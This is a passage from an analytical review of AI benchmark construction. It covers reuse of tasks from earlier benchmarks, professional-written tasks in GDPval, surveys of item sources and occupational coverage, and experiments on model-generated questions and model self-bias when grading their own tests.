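Builders who reuse a benchmark usually take only some of its tasks. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) built *PersonaCUABench* to test whether agents can serve people who word the same request differently. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks so that they could reuse the scoring methods too. They kept 38 of the 200 tasks in Odysseys, where agents gather information from live websites, and 36 of the 112 in REAL, where agents do things like order food on copies of well-known sites.

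The builders left out about three-quarters of the tasks. They dropped duplicates, tasks that involved only navigation, and tasks on sites that block automated access. They also wanted tasks where people's preferences could reasonably differ. Many of the discarded tasks may be valid for another purpose, so the share that builders keep does not measure the original benchmark's quality.

For each task, a language model played four different people, such as a retiree or a student. It rewrote the request in each person's words and answered the agent's questions. Across nine models, agents met 69% of the requirements on average with the original wording and 44% with the new wording. Rewriting a reused task can therefore greatly change its difficulty.

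Some of that drop comes from the old scoring checks. In one task, the agent was supposed to send a job offer to a freelancer, but the simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price first. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the user gave it the top rating, but the old check failed it for not sending the offer. User-requested stops account for 11.2% of the cases that lost points. The checks worked for the original tasks but became partly invalid when the instructions changed.

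Teams can also reuse existing tasks to cover kinds they write few of themselves. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) introduce TAE-Bench, which measures how efficiently agents use their tools. They took 85 of its 191 tasks from open benchmarks and wrote the other 106. They call a task routine if the agent can follow explicit rules or standard procedures, such as applying an expense policy to receipts. In a strategic task, the agent must also infer something, such as which country's holidays explain the hours in a spreadsheet.

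| Origin of the task | Routine | Strategic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier benchmarks | 52 | 33 | 85 |
| Newly written | 96 | 10 | 106 |

Strategic tasks make up 39% of the reused tasks but only 9% of the new ones. This gap may have arisen because the builders wrote new tasks by working backward from a result they could verify, which may have led them toward jobs with explicit rules. The builders picked the reused tasks from benchmarks of long jobs, so the table doesn't show that earlier benchmarks in general contain more strategic tasks.

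The reused tasks make the results more precise. For an agent that passes half the strategic tasks, the standard error is about eight percentage points with all 43 tasks, but would be about 16 with only the ten new ones.

Liu and colleagues also had to do much of the work of building a benchmark, even though they reused existing tasks. They checked the inherited materials and had three people independently solve each of the 191 tasks. From these solutions, they mapped the facts and intermediate results that an agent might need for each task. They put the cost of TAE-Bench at about $12,000, including evaluation, or $63 per task. Even if all of that had gone to the 573 human solutions, it would be only $21 per solution, so the total probably leaves out much of the labor.

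### Professionals who submit their own work

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked professionals to turn their own work into tasks. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, and OpenAI has released 220 of them. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. The tasks therefore draw on both real work records and expert task writing.

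Recruits needed at least four years of experience in their occupation, and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They matched their requests to entries in O\*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, so the team could see which parts of a job were missing. Every task went through automated screening and at least three human reviews, averaging five, and contributors revised their tasks between reviews.

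OSWorld 2.0 used questionnaires to request much the same material that GDPval collected: a task, its files and the expected product. GDPval's recruits were well paid, received training and revised their work repeatedly. The questionnaires may therefore have failed because respondents had too little guidance and too little reason to continue, not because professionals are a poor source of tasks.

GDPval's tasks are based on real work but leave out some of what makes that work hard. The benchmark excludes tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Some of these also keep workplace procedures out of public tutorials. The instructions also explain the full context, which workers often have to figure out for themselves. When the team shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did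 worse, partly because it struggled to find the missing context.

Patwardhan and colleagues value each task by multiplying the time it takes by the median wage for the occupation. The average is $391, so the work in all 1,320 tasks is worth about $517,000. This total gives an idea of the scale, but it excludes the reviews and is not what OpenAI paid. The times are uncertain because they began as contributors' own estimates, which reviewers then corrected. For the 220 released tasks, the team gives the average as 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) in one analysis and 9.5 hours in another.

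Scoring also takes a lot of time, because professionals can contribute tasks with no simple right answer, and people then have to judge the results. Other professionals compare each AI system's product with the human one without knowing which is which, and a comparison takes more than an hour on average. Nine comparisons for each of the 220 released tasks come to 1,980 per model. The team also trained an automatic grader but does not consider it a full substitute. It agrees with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with each other 71% of the time.

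### The missing denominators

Builders usually publish the tasks they kept and say little about those they rejected. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. Its builders collected questions from forums and social media and found 1,112 that required tools and that a simple search could not answer. The final benchmark has 374 tasks.

Even this is only an approximate success rate. The builders don't say how many questions they had before the first screening. Where a category had no suitable user questions, annotators invented tasks from their own experience. They also rewrote open-ended questions to give them fixed answers, so some final tasks differ from what users asked.

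A source's share of the finished tasks can be misleading without the number of candidates it produced. In OSWorld 2.0, 90% of the final tasks came from brainstorming, but that figure doesn't show how many brainstormed ideas were rejected. Suppose the team had brainstormed 300 tasks and kept 97, and had collected eight from interviews and kept six. Brainstorming would have supplied far more of the benchmark, but an interview candidate would have been more than twice as likely to be kept. Builders would also need to know the hours spent on each source, since a source with many rejected ideas can still be the better choice if each idea takes little time.

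The counts also depend on how builders label mixed cases, such as a brainstormed task that an annotator adapted from a Reddit thread. Builders report nearly all of these figures themselves, and they have an interest in presenting their method as careful.

More complete records would still not show which source is best, because none of these teams assigned sources at random. OSWorld 2.0 relied on trained annotators for brainstorming and on outsiders for questionnaires. AgenticDataBench used a language model for skills missing from its company tasks. In each case, the people, the effort and the kind of task differ along with the source. A fair comparison would have the same people spend the same number of hours on each source, aim for the same kind of task and keep every rejected idea.

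## Surveys across benchmarks: which sources are used and what they cover

Surveys show how often builders use each source and how wide a range the resulting tasks cover. They don't allow a fair comparison of sources either, because they include only the benchmarks that builders finished and published. Bean and colleagues recorded where the items in 445 benchmarks for language models came from. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched the tasks of 43 agent benchmarks to a list of American occupations.

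### How the review chose and coded 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to discard papers that did not introduce a benchmark or that dealt with sound or video, which left 522. Twenty-nine specialists read those and accepted 445.

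To check the automated step, the team sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine relevant papers in that sample. If it missed one in nine relevant papers overall, the review lacks about 55 benchmarks, though nine papers are too few for a reliable estimate.

The inclusion rules have a clearer effect on the figures for sources. The reviewers excluded papers that only repackaged or slightly altered older benchmarks, so the review probably understates how common reuse is. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Because it stops in 2024, it includes few of the agent benchmarks that researchers use today.

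One reviewer answered a questionnaire about each paper, a second person converted the answers into a short list of options, and the first reviewer checked the result. For a random sample of 46 papers, two reviewers worked independently. Many questions allowed several answers, so the team measured agreement as the number of options both reviewers ticked divided by the number either ticked. If one ticks "handwritten" and "existing benchmark" and the other ticks "handwritten" and "model-generated", they share one of three options, so agreement is 33%. Average agreement was 54% on where the items came from and 38% on how the builders sampled them.

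The paper also reports kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when reviewers always agree. Two reviewers count as agreeing if their answers overlap by more than 30%, as in the example. Kappa is then 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the share of papers on which they agree. It was 0.56 for sources (*P* = 78%) and 0.12 for sampling (*P* = 56%, only slightly above chance). Some errors cancel out over 445 papers, but not if reviewers understood the categories differently. The percentages for sources are therefore rough, and those for sampling are even less reliable.

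### Where the items came from

Builders wrote at least some items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks and took items from existing benchmarks in 42.6%. Exams for people and other existing material supplied items in 38.2%, and language models generated items in 31.2%. These shares add up to 155% because a benchmark can have several sources. Existing benchmarks are the most common source among benchmarks with a single source, but only 7.7% of all the benchmarks, or about 34, take items solely from them.

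Some of the overlap comes from items with more than one origin. In SWT-Bench, for example, agents write tests that reproduce software bugs. The bugs come from SWE-bench, which took them from GitHub, so the reviewers recorded both real tasks and another benchmark as sources.

The review's categories also differ from the four sources in MCU. None of its percentages counts wikis or simulator data separately. A task from a wiki could count as existing material, or as handwritten if somebody rephrased it. Template generation is also hard to identify. Bean and colleagues write that 47.5% of benchmarks include synthetic examples, compared with 31.2% that include items from language models, so the larger figure presumably includes examples generated from templates.

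The paper gives the 38.2% figure two meanings. In the results section, it is the share that used exams and other existing material. In the recommendations and on Bean and colleagues' project page, it is the share that reused benchmarks or exams. Both can't be right, because if 42.6% reused benchmarks, the share that reused benchmarks or exams must be at least 42.6%. The appendix describes the question reviewers answered but gives no counts for it. If the results section is correct, between 42.6% and 80.8% used benchmarks, exams or other existing material, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

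### How builders choose among possible items

After choosing a source, builders still have to decide which items to take from it. Suppose a builder wants to test whether models can answer questions about tax. Downloading an old accountancy exam because it is at hand is convenience sampling. Taking every tax forum question that is less than a year old and has an accepted answer is criterion sampling. In targeted sampling, the builder lists the branches of tax law and picks questions for each. In random sampling, the builder picks questions at random from a record of all those people asked a tax office.

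| Sampling method | Benchmarks that used it at all | Benchmarks that used nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 39.3% for convenience sampling is the sum of two figures in the results section, the 12.3% of benchmarks that used it alone and the 27.0% that combined it with other methods. Bean and colleagues give the total as 27.0% in their recommendations, but 39.3% fits the rest of the table better. Benchmarks with a single method make up 47.6%, so if all the others used at least two, the column of totals must add up to at least 152%. It adds up to 158% with 39.3% but only 146% with 27.0%.

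In practice, the sampling methods are hard to tell apart. For example, the reviewers recorded WebShop, a benchmark set in a simulated online store, as using convenience, targeted and criterion sampling.

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. For the rest, the simple standard error for generalized accuracy does not account for any bias from the builders' choices.

Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, which divides the task space into groups and draws from each. Both methods need a list of the whole space. A simulator's item table or an archive of support requests can serve as that list, at least for the tasks it contains. Brainstorming can't provide such a list, because it leaves out the tasks nobody thought of. Builders who brainstorm can still use targeted sampling by first listing the kinds of task they want.

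Reuse doesn't have to mean convenience sampling. The builders of Harbor-Index, for example, selected their reused tasks by rules.

### New items or reused ones

Bean and colleagues are concerned about control and contamination, so they advise builders to prefer new items to reused ones. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an article for the news site Transformer, Bean, Hafner and colleagues add that reuse reduces the range of tasks across benchmarks as a whole. If ten benchmarks borrow from the same exam, we may learn little more from a model's ten scores than from one. The article also argues that reuse has a benefit, because working on an existing dataset helps to improve it.

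Benchmark items written from scratch can also leak into training data later. The review praises GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for being written from scratch, but notes that models scored much lower on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that GSM8K had since leaked.

One advantage of adapting an existing dataset is that the original provides a baseline, which an entirely new benchmark lacks. Under the review's checklist, builders who adapt a dataset should explain what they changed and compare results on the new version with results on the original. If scores fall, the comparison shows how much the changes matter.

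Reusing existing material also saves time. *SO-Arena* (2026), a test of "System One" decisions (psychologists' term for quick, intuitive judgments), has 2,919 tasks from 40 public datasets, benchmarks and simulated environments. It keeps the original labels as the correct answers and leaves out items whose labels looked doubtful to human or AI reviewers. Writing that many tasks at the first OSWorld's rate of about five hours each would take more than 14,000 hours. Quick decisions are probably easier to write than desktop tasks, so the saving is smaller than that, but few teams could write tasks across SO-Arena's 11 subject areas from scratch.

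Reused tasks also have a known difficulty, because earlier systems have already attempted them. A builder can therefore remove the easy ones before running any new tests. Earlier results are less useful once the builder changes the tasks, as PersonaCUABench's rewritten requests showed.

*DSABench* (2026), which tests agents that work with several databases, illustrates a drawback of reusing existing benchmarks. It combines material from three of them into 815 tasks, with 537 from Spider, 254 from BIRD and 24 from LiveSQLBench. Having to combine the old material gives models something new to do, but the paper acknowledges that they may have seen Spider's and BIRD's questions or database layouts in training. Those two benchmarks account for 97% of the tasks.

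Bean and colleagues did not compare the validity of new and reused datasets among their 445 benchmarks, so their advice rests on reasoning. The advice is strongest when the old dataset is public and popular and its tasks suit a different purpose, and weaker when the alternative is a small new dataset that a few people wrote in a hurry.

### Matching tasks to occupations

The review shows where items come from but not what they cover. To measure coverage, Wang and colleagues needed a list of work independent of what benchmark builders had chosen to test. They used O\*NET, the government database of occupations, which GDPval's builders had also consulted. It sorts occupations into 23 job families, such as legal work, management, and computer and mathematical work, which Wang and colleagues call domains. Their list of 41 skills, including "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", comes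 from O\*NET's description of what people do in their jobs.

They included a benchmark if its systems act step by step in an interactive environment and at least some of its tasks resemble real work. The 43 they chose contain 72,342 tasks. Wang and colleagues calculate coverage as follows:

coverage = categories touched / all categories

Suppose a benchmark has four tasks: two bug fixes, a lease review and a budget. They cover 3 of 23 job families (computer and mathematical, legal, and business and financial), or 13.0%. Adding a thousand more bug fixes wouldn't change that coverage, but adding one task about a patient's medical chart would raise it to 4 of 23, or 17.4%.

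GPT-5 matched each task to categories, choosing all that applied from the full list. To save money, Wang and colleagues sampled the larger benchmarks, usually taking 300 tasks from each, so GPT-5 matched 10,288 tasks in all. Sampling probably missed few categories, since one that appears in 1% of a benchmark's tasks has a 95% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300.

The paper gives two different accounts of its manual check. The main text reports that two annotators examined 90 random tasks, and that their agreement with the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. The appendix reports three annotators, 20 tasks from every benchmark (860 in total), and agreement of 92% and 93%. Both accounts suggest that the model usually matched tasks correctly. But even a few errors can affect coverage, because one wrong match is enough to add a category. Some tasks are also ambiguous. Building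 a music recommendation system, for example, could count as media work or as programming.

### What 43 benchmarks cover together

Together, the 43 benchmarks touch 13 of 23 domains (56.5%) and 35 of 41 skills (85.4%). The paper's domain percentages are multiples of 1/23, so the domains counted are broad job families. Skill coverage is higher because many occupations share the same skills. Lawyers, nurses and programmers all have to get information, so a task from any of these jobs can touch that skill.

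The 23 families also include physical work such as manufacturing, which a benchmark on a computer can hardly test. Only two of the 43 benchmarks deal with physical work, so most of them could not realistically cover all 23 families.

GDPval alone covers 11 job families (48%), and the other 42 benchmarks add only two more. Its coverage is much lower when measured by occupation. Wang and colleagues count 743 occupations that involve computers. GDPval includes 44 occupations by its own labels, so it covers at most 6% of that list.

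### Why 220 tasks can cover more than 12,000

The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how many job families it covers. GDPval's 220 released tasks fall into 11 job families (47.8%). WorkArena has 16,833 tasks by Wang and colleagues' count but covers only six families (26.1%), and WebShop has 12,251 but covers only two (8.7%). Nine freelance projects from the Remote Labor Index cover five.

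*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) has 33 tasks for ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle things like technical support and staff requests. Filling each task's template with preset values, such as the name of a menu or the specifications of a laptop, produced 19,912 versions, or about 600 per task. Twelve tasks that sort or filter lists account for 6,900 of these, and five that fill in forms account for 5,000. Wang and colleagues don't explain why their count is lower, but the difference hardly matters for coverage because more versions of the same task add no job families.

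Templates make it easier to check that tasks are feasible, a benefit that a coverage figure doesn't show. Drouin and colleagues wrote a program that solves each of the 33 tasks, so they could use it to confirm that the versions are feasible. Doing the same for 19,912 unrelated tasks would take much more work.

WebShop's tasks cover only shopping, even though people wrote their descriptions without templates. *WebShop* (2022) introduced a simulated store with more than 1.1 million products from Amazon's website, where every task is to find and buy a product that fits a description. *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions* (2024) reports that crowd workers wrote all 12,087 descriptions. It also reports that the store's five product categories have little in common, so the tasks vary a good deal within shopping. In fashion, for example, 95.9% of the product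 attributes appear in no other category.

GDPval's tasks instead come from 44 occupations. Both its list of occupations and the one Wang and colleagues use follow the US government's job classification, so some of GDPval's high coverage results from how its tasks were chosen. The ranking might change under a different measure, such as the variety of tool sequences the tasks require.

Wang and colleagues shuffled their sampled tasks and drew them in small batches, stopping once new categories became rare. They drew an average of 14 tasks for WebShop and 100 for WorkArena. For GDPval, they went through all 220 tasks every time.

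In these examples, coverage depends mostly on the range of work the builders drew from, and less on who or what wrote the tasks. People wrote both WebShop's descriptions and GDPval's tasks, with opposite results for coverage. SWE-bench's 2,294 real tasks touch only three job families because they all come from software projects. By contrast, ColBench's 20,020 automatically generated tasks touch ten job families. Wang and colleagues still object that ColBench's individual tasks are simple and involve few domains. They advise builders who generate tasks to start from realistic combinations of domains and skills instead of abstract templates.

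WebShop tests shopping, and WorkArena tests the use of one company's software. Neither was meant to represent the American economy, so their low figures are a problem only if someone treats the scores as evidence about work in general.

### Touching a category is not representing it

A category counts as covered if it has at least one task. Suppose a benchmark has 991 programming tasks and one task from each of nine other job families. It covers 10 of the 23 families, or 43.5%, but an agent that can only program could score 99.1%.

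The real benchmarks are unbalanced in the same direction. Computer and mathematical work dominates them, though it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering*, found 291 benchmarks for software engineering alone. Management makes up only 1.4% of the examples that Wang and colleagues matched, and legal work 0.3%, or about 60 examples, yet both fields count as covered. They estimate that 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks involve computers, so the need for physical work doesn't explain the gap.

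These percentages are based on 19,179 examples, more than the 10,288 tasks in the sample, probably because Wang and colleagues counted a task once for each job family it relates to.

The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment by the paper's weighting. They rarely include interaction with other people, which most jobs involve.

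Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience. Builders favor fields such as programming, where they can state a task clearly in writing and check the result automatically. This resembles convenience sampling on a larger scale, because the choice of fields can still follow what is easy to test even if each team samples carefully within its own field.

A match also doesn't show that a task is realistic. A benchmark can cover accounting with a question about one invoice, while a real accountant has to find the invoice, notice that it conflicts with a contract and ask someone about it. As a rough guide to realism, Wang and colleagues counted the skills each task needs. About 27% of tasks need only one skill, and 33% need four or more.

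### Control and realism

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, sorts benchmarks into four groups by how builders made the tasks. In the first, experts write tasks with reference answers. In the second, builders convert real requests, such as GitHub issues or questions about spreadsheets. In the third, they start from an environment, such as a set of working websites, and add goals that a program can check. In the fourth, they reproduce professional work, with many related files and a product to deliver.

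According to Xu and colleagues, these methods "trade controllability for realism". An expert who writes a finance question decides which numbers appear and which answer is right, but a person at work would rarely receive the question in that form. A simulated office with shared files and business services is closer to a real job, but it also gives an agent more ways to succeed or fail, and the builder can't foresee them all. Real requests, which provide authentic content, and interactive environments, which provide software the agent can act in, fall between these two.

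OSWorld 2.0's builders had to recreate whole web services, which fits this account. But Xu and colleagues reached their conclusion by reading about benchmarks, not by measuring control or realism. Realism is also hard to judge. Bean and colleagues' reviewers agreed only 32% of the time when they rated how closely a benchmark's task resembles real use. Xu and colleagues add that professional tasks usually cost more to build and check, so a team with more money may be able to improve realism without giving up as much control.

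The groups overlap as well. GDPval could belong with the expert-written benchmarks, for example, but Xu and colleagues place it with professional work.

In practice, a task source often limits which work a benchmark covers. A builder who collects GitHub issues will get software tasks, however carefully they choose among them. Xu and colleagues also write that "Task sources determine how tasks are built, not which work they cover," which is true in the sense that builders can apply any of the four methods to law, medicine or programming. But they acknowledge that coverage depends on the data source for real requests, and on the design of the environment for interactive tasks.

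Eight benchmarks that Xu and colleagues sort into groups also appear in Wang and colleagues' table, which allows a rough comparison.

| How builders made the tasks | Benchmark | Job families touched (of 23) | Skills touched (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert design | GAIA | 11 | 11 |
| Real requests | SWE-bench | 3 | 7 |
| Interactive environment | WebArena | 9 | 18 |
| Interactive environment | OSWorld | 7 | 19 |
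| Interactive environment | AppWorld | 7 | 15 |
| Interactive environment | VisualWebArena | 7 | 12 |
| Professional work | GDPval | 11 | 24 |
| Professional work | TheAgentCompany | 7 | 23 |

Job families show no clear pattern. GAIA, a set of research questions on many subjects, touches as many job families as GDPval, although it is one of the two benchmarks where annotators and the model most often disagreed about the matches. GAIA touches less than half as many skills as GDPval, probably because its questions cover many fields but all require the same kind of work, finding an answer.

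The two benchmarks of professional work involve the most skills. TheAgentCompany, which simulates a company's internal services, has only 175 tasks and covers no more job families than OSWorld, but its tasks involve 23 skills. This supports the idea that such tasks reproduce more of what people do at work. But the comparison is weak because two of the four groups contain a single benchmark, and a builder who aims for realism may also try to include many skills.

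## Experiments on tasks written by people and by language models

Published benchmarks differ in subject, age and purpose as well as in who wrote their tasks. An experiment can hold most of the other differences constant by having a language model write new questions for an existing test, using the same passages and rules as the original writers. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović did this for two reading tests that use Wikipedia passages.

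### Recreating two reading tests

The first test, CondaQA, is about negation. One passage describes a man who lost nearly everything in a fire except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterward. CondaQA also has three edited versions of each passage. One rewords the negation, one changes what it applies to (the guitar burns too) and one removes it. The four versions form a bundle, and a model that understands the passage should answer the question correctly for all of them. The second test, DROP, has questions about quantities that may require counting, comparing or subtracting. Some DROP questions have a compositional edit, which adds a step to the reasoning.

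Gill and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from April 2024, to write new questions and edits. Instructions modeled on those for the original crowd workers produced few valid questions, so the team wrote new prompts. The new CondaQA prompt asked the model to find what the passage negates, work out what follows from that, and then write a question about it. In samples of 16, still only 37.5% of the questions for CondaQA and 25% of those for DROP were valid.

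Filtering helped more. The model wrote eight questions per passage, checked each against the rules in separate calls, and kept the first that passed. The most useful CondaQA filter rejected questions that restated the negation. The DROP filters rejected questions that took little reasoning, combined several questions or needed outside knowledge. The team also improved the DROP prompt by listing nine kinds of reasoning to try, but a similar list made the CondaQA questions much worse.

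In the final samples of 100 or so, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. All 16 DROP questions in the last small sample had been valid. At a true rate of 88.7%, about one sample of 16 in seven contains no faults, but a builder who stopped there would have thought the method flawless. The edits varied more, since rewording a negation usually worked, while most compositional edits needed a person to check them. The team read 421 questions and 926 edits in all, so the method still required a lot of human work.

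### Which questions researchers preferred

Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated items with human-written ones and judged which better followed the guidelines. Gill and colleagues report that the researchers often preferred the generated items. For questions, the preference was slight. Calculated from the percentages, the generated CondaQA questions had 11 wins, 10 losses and 10 ties, and the generated DROP questions had 8 wins, 6 losses and 18 ties. For compositional edits, the researchers preferred the human versions by 11 to 6.

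They also rated validity, accepting 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones, a difference of two questions. Gill and colleagues think the human-written questions are mostly fine despite the low rate, and that crowd workers read the guidelines loosely and added some flair. If so, a validity rate depends a good deal on how strictly the checker reads the rules. The researcher who had checked the earlier samples accepted 77.4% of the same generated questions.

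Having another model check the questions carries its own risk. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a Gemini model and an OpenAI model graded multiple-choice questions, and both gave higher average scores to model-written questions than to real ones from the SAT, the American college admission test. The Gemini judge, for example, gave Gemini's questions an average of 4.89 and the SAT's 4.80. The gaps are small, but they suggest that a model may score questions higher partly because they resemble its own writing.

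### Easier for models, at least in these samples

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues used valid generated questions that at least two of three online annotators answered the same way. They ran five models on both versions of each test. The CondaQA figures below are percentages of correct answers on the unedited passages. The DROP figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit.

| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
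|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

Every model did better on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. The models' ranking stayed the same on DROP but changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o went from last to first. Llama 3.3, however, answered all four versions correctly in 51.2% of the human-written bundles but only 36.4% of the generated ones, and fell from first place to last on this measure. Qwen2.5 also did slightly worse on generated bundles.

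The large gap on DROP is probably misleading. The human-written questions in the sample were ones that already had compositional edits, and they were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, almost the same as its 84.8 on the generated questions. The team checked whether the share of numerical answers explained the difference and found that it didn't. So GPT-4 Turbo's questions were easier than this sample, but perhaps not easier than DROP's human-written questions in general. The CondaQA sample doesn't have this problem, and its gaps are smaller. The agreement check may also have made the generated sets easier, since people are more likely to disagree about hard questions.

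The samples are also small, with 66 generated DROP questions, 59 generated CondaQA questions and 44 complete CondaQA bundles. The best and worst models on the generated CondaQA questions are only about five questions apart, so the new ranking could be largely due to chance.

Generated questions may be easier because they are shorter. Those for CondaQA average 18 words, compared with 27 for the human-written ones, so they may contain fewer complications. Gill and colleagues also suggest that their step-by-step prompts may have made the questions more valid but less difficult. Questions that are easy for models may still be hard for people, however. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites evidence that students sometimes score lower on model-written questions, even when experts have reviewed the questions favorably.

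GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model. A current one would probably follow the guidelines better and might write harder questions, but validity and difficulty don't necessarily improve together.

### When a model takes its own test

Even a test of suitable difficulty can be unfair if a model wrote it, because the test can favor that model over others. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-bias and studies it in translation, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts for each translation direction, and all three translated every text. They translated from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. The team avoided widely used languages because the three models translate them almost perfectly, which leaves little bias to measure.

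In the full version of the experiment, the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations. The judgments give each translator a rank for each text, with 1 the best, and the team calculated:

self-bias of model A = A's average rank on its own test − A's average rank on the other models' tests

A negative value means that A does better on its own test than elsewhere. These are the average ranks for the four directions into English:

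| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2, or −0.550. Each model comes first on its own test, so someone choosing a translator would pick a different one depending on the test. The formula measures relative preference, not distance from the truth. The other two models also favor themselves, which pushes Claude down on their tests and makes its self-bias look larger.

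Part of the effect comes from the texts and part from the judging. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues also scored the translations with MetricX-QE, an independent program that rates translation quality.

| Self-bias, into English | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Model writes the texts and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

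For GPT-4.1, most of the bias was already there with an independent scorer. For Claude, most of it appeared when Claude also judged.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from repetitive text with features specific to each model. Texts by the same model resembled one another more than they resembled texts by other models, even when they were on different topics. The models rely on a few familiar patterns in languages where they are weaker. Heavy repetition spoiled 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. A model seems to translate its own repetitive text better than other models do, and as a judge it may recognize its own style. Claude's results fit the first part of this explanation, since it repeated itself least and had the smallest bias from the texts alone.

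When the models wrote in English, self-bias was no more than about 0.15 in either direction. The pattern was similar for open-ended chat questions, where Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English or Korean. But GPT-4.1's was −0.205 in English, nearly the same as its −0.218 in Bemba, so weak language skills can't be the whole cause. Builders who generate tasks in English can expect less of this bias, but not necessarily none.

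More varied texts reduced self-bias somewhat. From each model's 200 texts, the team selected the 50 least like the rest and compared them with 50 random ones, using the independent scorer. Self-bias fell by nearly a fifth for Gemini (from −0.207 to −0.170) and GPT-4.1 (from −0.240 to −0.195), and for Claude it went from −0.053 to slightly positive. The original prompt had already asked for different topics, lengths and styles, so asking for variety evidently wasn't enough.

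When a model had to write its own translation along with each text, it produced texts that were easier to translate. Gemini's error score on Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73. A model that has to supply a solution with every benchmark task may likewise stick to tasks it can solve.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied self-bias in tests with fixed answers, such as mathematics problems. They divide a model's score on a test it wrote by the average score of a group of reference models, then subtract the same ratio for a human-written test. A positive result means favoritism. If a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and matches their average on the human test, its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10. For seven models, the average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

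This definition uses a human-written test as the standard, whereas Xu and colleagues use the other models. The standard isn't perfect, because some models may have seen the human-written test in training. Those models would do unusually well on it, which would hide their self-bias.

Yuan and colleagues tested three possible causes of self-bias separately. To measure the effect of wrong answers, they kept the human-written questions and had each model write the answer key. A model that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will put 54 in the key, then earn a point for giving the same wrong answer. Wrong answers accounted for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of topics accounted for 18% and 11%, and the style of writing for 15% and 9%. These shares are approximate because the three effects overlap in mathematics, where they add up to more than the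 total self-bias. The team also used o3-mini in place of human annotators for some of the work, which adds to the uncertainty.

Wrong answer keys can't explain the translation results, because those tests had no answer key. The closest equivalent is a model judging its own translations. In both experiments, some of the bias arises because the model being tested also decides what counts as correct. Benchmark builders can avoid this by having a program, a person or at least a different model decide, but that doesn't remove the bias that comes from the questions themselves.

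*SILENCER* uses several generators to reduce self-bias. The models combine their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and look at one another's answers before deciding on the answer key. Their tests are then merged, with more weight given to those whose results agree with the merged test. Across three subjects and two methods of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with scores on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

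Merging the tests reduced self-bias the most. In mathematics, the changes to individual questions lowered it from 0.121 to 0.100, merging lowered it to 0.022, and adding the weights lowered it to 0.014. A benchmark builder could therefore remove much of the bias by mixing questions from several models. However, mixing doesn't correct faulty questions. As judged by o3-mini, the full set of changes raised the share of correct answers only from 87.7% to 89.2%. The remaining errors still add noise, though they favor one model less strongly.

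### Questions generated from documents

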